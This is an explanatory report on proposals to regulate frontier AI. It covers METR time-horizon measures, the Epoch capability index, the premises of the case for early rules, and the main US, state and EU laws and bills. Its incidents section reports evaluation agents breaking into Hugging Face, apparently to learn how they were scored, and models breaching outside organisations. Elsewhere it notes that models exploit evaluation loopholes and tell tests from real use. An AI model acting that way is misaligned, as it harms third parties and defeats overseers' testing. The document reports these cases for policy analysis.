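# Calls to regulate frontier AI soon, and the case that it will advance rapidly over the next five years

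## What is being asked for, and what counts as rapid progress

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Many researchers, legislators and company heads want governments to place binding rules on the firms that build these models soon, because they expect the models to become far more capable by about 2031. Some of their opponents would stop development altogether, some want few rules or none, and some think change will come slowly enough to leave time for deliberation.

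*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI more narrowly, for regulators, as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can serve many purposes, so the definition excludes a specialised program for designing toxic molecules, however dangerous. It covers models that could be dangerous, not just those known to be, because nobody can reliably tell before training which models will turn out dangerous. The paper therefore suggested starting with models whose training takes more than some very large amount of computation. Lawmakers have usually set thresholds based on this training compute or on the developer's revenue.

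A capability is what a model can do when tested, regardless of how many people use it or what effects that use has. A model that can break into a computer network has that capability even if its developer blocks such requests and no customer ever makes one.

Guardrails are binding requirements that developers test a model, admit outside auditors, report incidents, protect the model from theft or hold back its release. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that the leading proposals in Congress include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their own systems. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei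 of Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors, but the accord is voluntary and so is not a guardrail in this sense.

### From the pause letter to the autumn of 2026

The public calls began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but it proposed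 no policy. Hinton and Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

The calls of autumn 2026 differ in who makes them and how little time they allow. In September, Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that laboratories "should be required" to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development. In November, Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board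 member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that AI would cause mass deaths or the overthrow of the government within six months. The magazine called that timing an outlier, even among people who fear such disasters.

### Measuring in hours

Much of the alarm is based on one chart, in which METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, plots the length of task that each new model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, which they call a time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

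They started with people. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks while a clock ran, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that successes at 30 minutes and two hours would make a one-hour task. The shortest tasks take seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a trading program takes eight hours. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

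chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The 50% time horizon is h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If it is five times shorter, the curve gives a model with a one-hour horizon an 80% chance on a 12-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task. On METR's data, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

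The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it for the time an AI can keep working by itself. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a human. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

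Human task time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found almost no rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. They also note that for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid timings. They do not dispute the exponential growth. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not build in the trend.

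### Measuring on a single scale

Time horizons cover software tasks. For a wider view, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method, which resembles chess ratings: a player's rating reflects the strength of the opposition, and a model's score reflects the difficulty of the tests it does well on. Every model has a capability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Then:

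expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. In practice, Epoch AI starts with the scores and uses software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all of them together. A new model that scored 59% and 72% on these two tests would get a capability estimate near 150, although Epoch AI requires at least four informative scores before it lists a model.

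Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum. A gain of 20 points therefore means only that the improvement is as large as the gap between those two models. The ECI covers far more kinds of test than a time horizon does, but a point of ECI is harder to picture than an hour of work.

### Four things "rapid progress" can mean

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people arguing about AI timelines often mean different things. "Rapid progress" also has at least four meanings.

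Higher test scores are the easiest kind of progress to establish. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% in less than a year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

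A stronger claim is that AI completes longer tasks without help. Evidence for it includes time horizons and companies' records of their own work. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of its agents (models that act over many steps with software tools) rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Automating a whole job requires still more. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, so someone whose job includes both is still needed. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its measurements of how long tasks take humans come from people new to the project, who are slower than experienced staff. Its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. And most jobs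 involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

Rapid progress can also mean change in the economy, which depends on firms as much as on models. Bengio and colleagues think capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to level off, but they write that effects on society are harder to judge and that people need time to fit AI into their work.

So a forecaster can, without contradiction, expect steep gains on tests and doubt that output or employment will change much. The journalist Derek Thompson holds a similar view. He expects AI to be more chaotic than sceptics believe and less important economically than most of its boosters predict. Ramez Naam questions an earlier step, from test results to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calls current capabilities impressive but argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that AI handles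 far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply.

Which meaning of rapid progress matters depends on the proposed rule. Arguing for retraining programmes requires evidence about jobs, while arguing for security tests requires only that a model could do serious damage, and such a model could arrive well before any effect shows up in economic statistics.

### How fast, and what to do

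How fast AI will advance is a factual question, though the answer is uncertain. What governments should do about it depends both on that answer and on how much one trusts companies, regulators and rival states. Some people who expect rapid progress support regulation and others oppose it, and people who expect slow progress are also divided.

Bengio expects capabilities to keep rising and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", but in a 2024 article with Daniel Ek of Spotify, he had argued that regulating theoretical harms pre-emptively would stifle innovation. He accepted rules against known harms. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long doubted that today's methods will lead to human-level AI. He told a Senate panel in May 2023 that a new agency should review AI systems before wide release,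 and he said that spring that he was worried about unreliable AI in wide use, not superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, also thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. He would regulate applications instead.

| | Wants binding rules on developers | Opposes them, or most of them |
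|---|---|---|
| **Expects rapid progress** | Yoshua Bengio | Mark Zuckerberg |
| **Doubts it** | Gary Marcus | Yann LeCun |

Some prominent politicians in Washington fit in neither row. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson says that the companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Trump says that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Senator Maria Cantwell wants strong federal standards and independent testing. None of the three forecasts the pace of AI in the article, and their positions on regulation don't show whether they expect rapid progress.

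### The argument in steps

Reduced to its premises, the case for acting soon runs as follows:

1. The capabilities of frontier models will grow fast over the next few years.
2. Some of those capabilities will be dangerous enough to threaten public safety.
3. Legislatures take years to pass a law and bring it into force.
4. Companies will not restrain themselves enough in the meantime.
5. Therefore governments should make binding rules now.

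Premises 1 and 3 belong together because what matters is how fast the technology moves relative to the law. If models improved slowly, a slow legislature could still respond in time. For premise 2, Anderljung and colleagues give examples of dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They add that such abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is on the market, and that models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. They also support premise 4, calling self-regulation an important first step that is unlikely to be enough, but Johnson rejects that premise outright.

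Marcus reaches the conclusion without premise 1, because he thinks the models already in use do enough harm to justify oversight.

The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that rules written now will do more good than harm, even though the people writing them cannot know what the models of 2029 will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues saw this difficulty and warned against both overregulation and moving too slowly for the technology. A person could accept all four listed premises and still object that a bad law passed early may be harder to fix than a gap in the law.

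## The case for binding rules now

Advocates of early rules usually start with the resources going into AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) reported that spending on training the leading models was tripling every year. Each year, chips also gave 1.4 times more computing for the money, and better algorithms made training 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates meant that the effective computing behind the best models was growing about tenfold a year. The paper, which *Science* published in May 2024, gave no date for AI that outperforms people across many critical fields. It treated this decade or the next as a serious possibility, and the argument for early rules does not depend on a firmer forecast.

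In *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, Anthropic cited rising test scores to argue for regulation. Models' scores on SWE-bench, a set of real coding problems, had risen from 2% to 49% in a year. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores had risen from 39% to 77%, close to human experts' 81%. Anthropic also said it had warned in 2023 that models might pose real risks within two to three years, both in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It conceded that models in 2024 still gave a would-be weapon maker little beyond what existing software and the internet offered.

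In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a real danger to cybersecurity and put banks and critical infrastructure at risk. About biological weapons he wrote only that the risks "may soon follow". By this account, the cyber warning had come true roughly on time, but the biological one had not yet. Both assessments come from Anthropic, which also sells the models.

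Many AI laws regulate particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such laws would miss some of the worst cases, because criminals and hostile governments don't answer to a sector regulator. One reason to place the rules on developers is that far fewer people could build a frontier model than could misuse one. Building one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, and running one cost far less.

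Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMa model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 turning LLaMa into an imitation of ChatGPT, though later research suggests that such imitations fall short of the original. A model can also improve after release. Users found that telling a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and a test before release can easily miss an ability that nobody yet knows how to bring out. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules have to start during development, since someone could steal a model before its release.

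### Agents outside their test environments

Advocates gained more concrete evidence from incidents in 2026. Reuters reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached, or tried to reach, outside systems during testing.

The largest known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Attackers broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR investigated independently and reported in August that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find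 out how the evaluation was scored.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches happened during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured, going back to April.

These incidents show that current agents can break into real organisations' systems, and that a developer can be slow to notice. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, and by then the victim had already disclosed it. The incidents also happened during testing, so a law that required checks only when a model went on sale would have applied too late. This supports the argument for rules that start during development.

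The two incidents are weaker evidence that AI is slipping out of human control. A misconfigured evaluation is a human mistake, and a swarm of agents hunting for a scoring method doesn't look like a bid for power. A sceptic could fairly call both cases security failures and ask for better security. But the advocates' argument doesn't depend on a loss of control, because outside organisations bore the risk of tests they had never agreed to and relied on the developers to tell them.

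OpenAI has since proposed a legal duty to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose protected systems its models enter without authorisation. A rule must explicitly include this kind of case to cover it. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's audit bill counted loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it caused death or bodily injury. That clause alone would not have required a developer to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

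### Delay in numbers

That Illinois bill is also the clearest example of how long laws take to take effect. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026), in Capitol News Illinois, called its annual independent audits a first in the nation. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the signing, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

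If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, the growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ doubling time in months)

Over 18 months, task length would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months, and about 6-fold if it doubled every seven. If the starting point is the 12-hour time horizon that Lee gives for Claude Opus 4.6, the best models would handle tasks that take a person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time the audits began. At the slower rate, they would handle tasks of about 71 hours, or a little under two working weeks. Both rates extrapolate from METR's past data, and the 12-hour figure is very uncertain.

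Europe took longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators added such rules before they reached agreement in December 2023. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. At a seven-month doubling time, that is about nine doublings, or more than 500-fold growth.

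By this arithmetic, lawmakers can know little about the models their rules will first apply to. The rules may still be useful, since an audit requirement covers whatever model exists in 2028. Illinois lawmakers also chose part of the delay by postponing the effective date from 2027 during the bill's passage, which Skadden notes gives developers time to build compliance programmes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists disclosure and whistleblower duties that start a year before the audits. A legislature worried about delay could therefore also shorten the gap between signature and enforcement, without waiting for its next bill.

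### Anthropic's eighteen months

In its October 2024 post, Anthropic wrote that governments should act urgently within eighteen months, or by about the end of April 2026. It feared that delay would produce "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing harm.

By that date California had enacted SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and New York had passed its RAISE Act. Amodei describes both as transparency laws, which he says should require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. The Illinois bill missed the deadline by a month, passing the legislature on 29 May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Congress had passed no comparable federal law.

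This met only part of Anthropic's request for transparency with some way to verify what developers publish, incentives to adopt better safety practices, and simple, narrow rules. Two large states had required transparency, but independent verification will have to wait for the Illinois audits.

The shortfall is partly because advocates asked for so little. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so Anthropic settled on transparency first and stricter law later, once there was evidence to guide it. He now thinks it is time for stricter law. In a legislative proposal in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that transparency alone is not sufficient, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He worries that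 the steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

Advocates have tended to state deadlines more precisely than their evidence allows. The window was described as "closing fast" in 2024, yet OpenAI still called it open in September 2026. Still, the breaches Anthropic disclosed date back to the month its eighteen-month deadline ran out, and the attack on Hugging Face came less than three months later.

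### What a voluntary pledge is worth

Slow legislatures would matter much less if companies reliably kept their own safety promises. A leading example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. It required stronger safeguards at each of several capability thresholds, and Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not provide them in time. In 2024 the company called policies like this a prototype for regulation.

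A rewritten policy without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a rival.

Amodei also gives a more general reason for rewriting such policies. He writes that, in Anthropic's experience, a fixed list of requirements for future models is likely to go wrong. Minor items can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list.

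Critics reply that a promise the company can rewrite does little to protect the public. In a letter to the Senate in September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter doesn't mention Anthropic's pledge, but the criticism applies to it.

The competition argument supports the critics. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had argued that without binding rules, companies might cut corners on safety to gain an edge. If a careful developer can't keep its promise because rivals would race ahead, only a rule that also covers those rivals will let it do so. Amodei's point about fixed lists counts against binding rules, because a bad list does more damage in a statute than in a company policy, and he says that legislation is much harder to change.

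Voluntary commitments sometimes work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 though no law required it. But OpenAI chose when to pause and for how long, and Anthropic dropped its pledge when keeping it might have become expensive.

### The calls of September 2026

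By September 2026, OpenAI and some of its critics agreed on that weakness in voluntary commitments. Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, signed the coalition's letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September. They asked the Senate for standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent evaluation of both models and their development, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders had no meaningful way to see whether firms were keeping even their own commitments.

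OpenAI had made its own appeal a week earlier. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that mandatory national regulation was needed because AI could speed up its own development. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also linked the appeal to OpenAI's agents having gone rogue. Lehane wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, all limited to the few laboratories at the frontier, and he urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that Brussels had just agreed to scale back a similar design. In early December the Associated Press still found no clear consensus in Congress on what a bill should contain.

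This was a change of emphasis for the company. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) had warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. A year later it was asking California to add to SB 53, and Lehane endorsed four more Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to support. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. Fortune cited an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's intention, and Anderljung and colleagues had warned that regulation can strengthen leading companies. OpenAI's support is therefore some evidence that a leading developer thinks it can operate under such rules, but poor evidence that a particular rule is good.

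### Acting without proof

The advocates still have to justify acting before anyone has shown how large the danger is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment for governments that Bengio chaired, calls this the evidence dilemma. AI can change faster than researchers can establish its risks. Governments that act on limited evidence may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and if capabilities jump suddenly, it may be too late for prevention. The 2026 edition adds that ineffective measures can become entrenched. It makes no policy recommendations, so it endorses neither early action nor waiting.

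Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue for preparing early because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. This holds only if the worst outcomes are bad enough and likely enough, which their opponents dispute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more selective. It rules out waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe, but grants that precautions taken on little evidence are more likely to backfire. Since capabilities don't usually leap when the inputs to AI grow steadily, it defers some risks until more evidence is available.

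*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions the demand for proof before acting, pointing out that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil-fuel industry around 1985 used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The comparison is imperfect because large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, while the case that AI could cause a catastrophe still relies heavily on forecasts and laboratory tests.

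Their practical proposal still holds despite that objection. If lawmakers want evidence, the first rules should help produce it, and Casper and colleagues set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so. A government that requires developers to report incidents will know more about incidents in two years, whichever side turns out to be right.

### Rules that need no forecast

Reporting requirements are first among the rules that advocates support however fast AI advances. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also call for whistleblower protection, registration of frontier systems, and access for outside auditors from the start of development. If progress stalls, these rules will have created some paperwork and reports with little of note in them.

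Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose stricter requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Anderljung and colleagues illustrate the idea with examples from biology. A chatbot that answers schoolchildren's questions would need no extra restrictions. A developer could sell an assistant that can help design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them, provided it is sold for its safe uses and with strong safeguards. A developer should not release an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, and should consider deleting it. Legislators could write such a scale into law without agreeing on whether or when the most dangerous assistant will arrive.

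Triggers depend on tests, however, and testing is getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds none doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

For this reason Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers. Before taking a high-risk step, a company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay within limits set by the government. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way. How hard the requirement is to meet would also depend on how fast AI advances. Developers can easily show that a weak model is safe, but with present methods they may be unable to show it for a very capable one,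 and the rule would then stop that model's development until somebody found a way.

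## The rules in force and the rules proposed

The laws of California, New York and Illinois make the largest developers publish a safety plan and follow it, but no American state yet makes a developer prove that a model is safe. The European Union requires more than these states do, and two bills in Congress would let a cabinet secretary suspend a model or order its shutdown.

### What a developer would have to do

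The most detailed American text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It has not become law, but it contains nearly every kind of guardrail now under discussion.

The bill starts with a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which abilities would make a model catastrophically dangerous, how it tests for them, how it would reduce the danger, and how it decides on release. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

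Once a company publishes its framework, its voluntary commitments become legally binding. But the company still writes the framework and can change it. Under the bill, it would have 30 days to publish its reasons for a significant change. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its pledge to pause, as long as it published its reasons and the new policy met whatever minimum the federal rules set.

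The developer would have to assess a model's risks before releasing it and publish the results by the day of release, but a bad result would not by itself block the release.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, and it counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to report the attack by 23 July, ten days after it ended, because the 72 hours start only once the developer notices an incident.

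Illinois will require annual compliance audits, in which an outsider checks whether a company followed its framework. The FRONTIER Act would add a second kind of audit for the biggest developers, in which organisations licensed by the Commerce Department judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. Their benchmark is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with very large expected benefits could pass despite a considerable risk.

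The developer would choose and pay its verifier, though verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. ARI, which published the coalition letter to the Senate, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the government eventually assign the verifiers, one for each area of risk.

A developer must also protect its unpublished model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, since anyone who copies them has the model. The bill requires the framework to cover this security and makes theft of the weights a reportable incident.

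### Switching a model off

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain incidents, including a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

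The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of any test. Lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion covers that attack, and a clearer clause would settle the question. A kill switch also does little about an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

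The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model before any harm occurs, after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and defying the order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Under the safety case that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted, the developer would instead have to justify going ahead.

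On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control directive led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, after officials concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu argues that the episode shows why the government needs a procedure. Officials had used a trade rule never meant for AI emergencies, and it gave them no option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide outage. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders. The act would give them a clear power to do so, but they would have to meet a higher standard of proof to use it.

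### The laws already passed

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to meet basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that none of the state laws below gives to an American state.

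| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations or if the Commission designates the model | Documentation; for the heavier tier, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
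| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, release reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, release reports, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
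| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protection | Fines, with a separate limit for later violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that assess or audit AI | Terms for assessments; a state register of auditors | – | 1 January 2027 by default |

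The three state laws are similar, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as borrowing many of its core duties from the other two. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), the act also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Those summaries matter because a developer may use a model internally for months before any customer sees it.

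California's two new laws, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the auditors. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can check AI systems against state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, says that most Californian laws take effect on the following 1 January unless they set their own date. A supply of credible auditors will be useful to Illinois, whose audits start a year later.

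None of this requires much of companies that already publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Even so, a company that stopped publishing its framework would now face a fine in California. But the laws offer little evidence that a legislature can make a frontier developer do something it strongly opposes.

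### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model has to report incidents and publish a report on each release. A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years needs a framework, a yearly compliance audit and an entry in a federal register. The licensed verifiers check developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

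The bill's timetable is slow for an emergency measure. If it became law on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have to issue the detailed rules by late December, and large developers would need frameworks and auditors by 1 July 2028. The biggest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first one able to take on a client, so the first verifier assessments might not begin until 2029.

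LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill entered the House on 23 July 2026 and went to two committees the same day. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lieu's bill entered the House on the same day as Obernolte's. Both will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January unless they pass first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

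Two senators have published broader plans, which Crowell & Moring also describe. Mark Warner of Virginia proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models, and would ban software designed to bypass AI safety controls. Maria Cantwell of Washington would make developers promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards, loss of control over agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human work. Her list is wider than the FRONTIER Act's because developers would have to report a dangerous capability even if it had not caused an incident. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run the tests.

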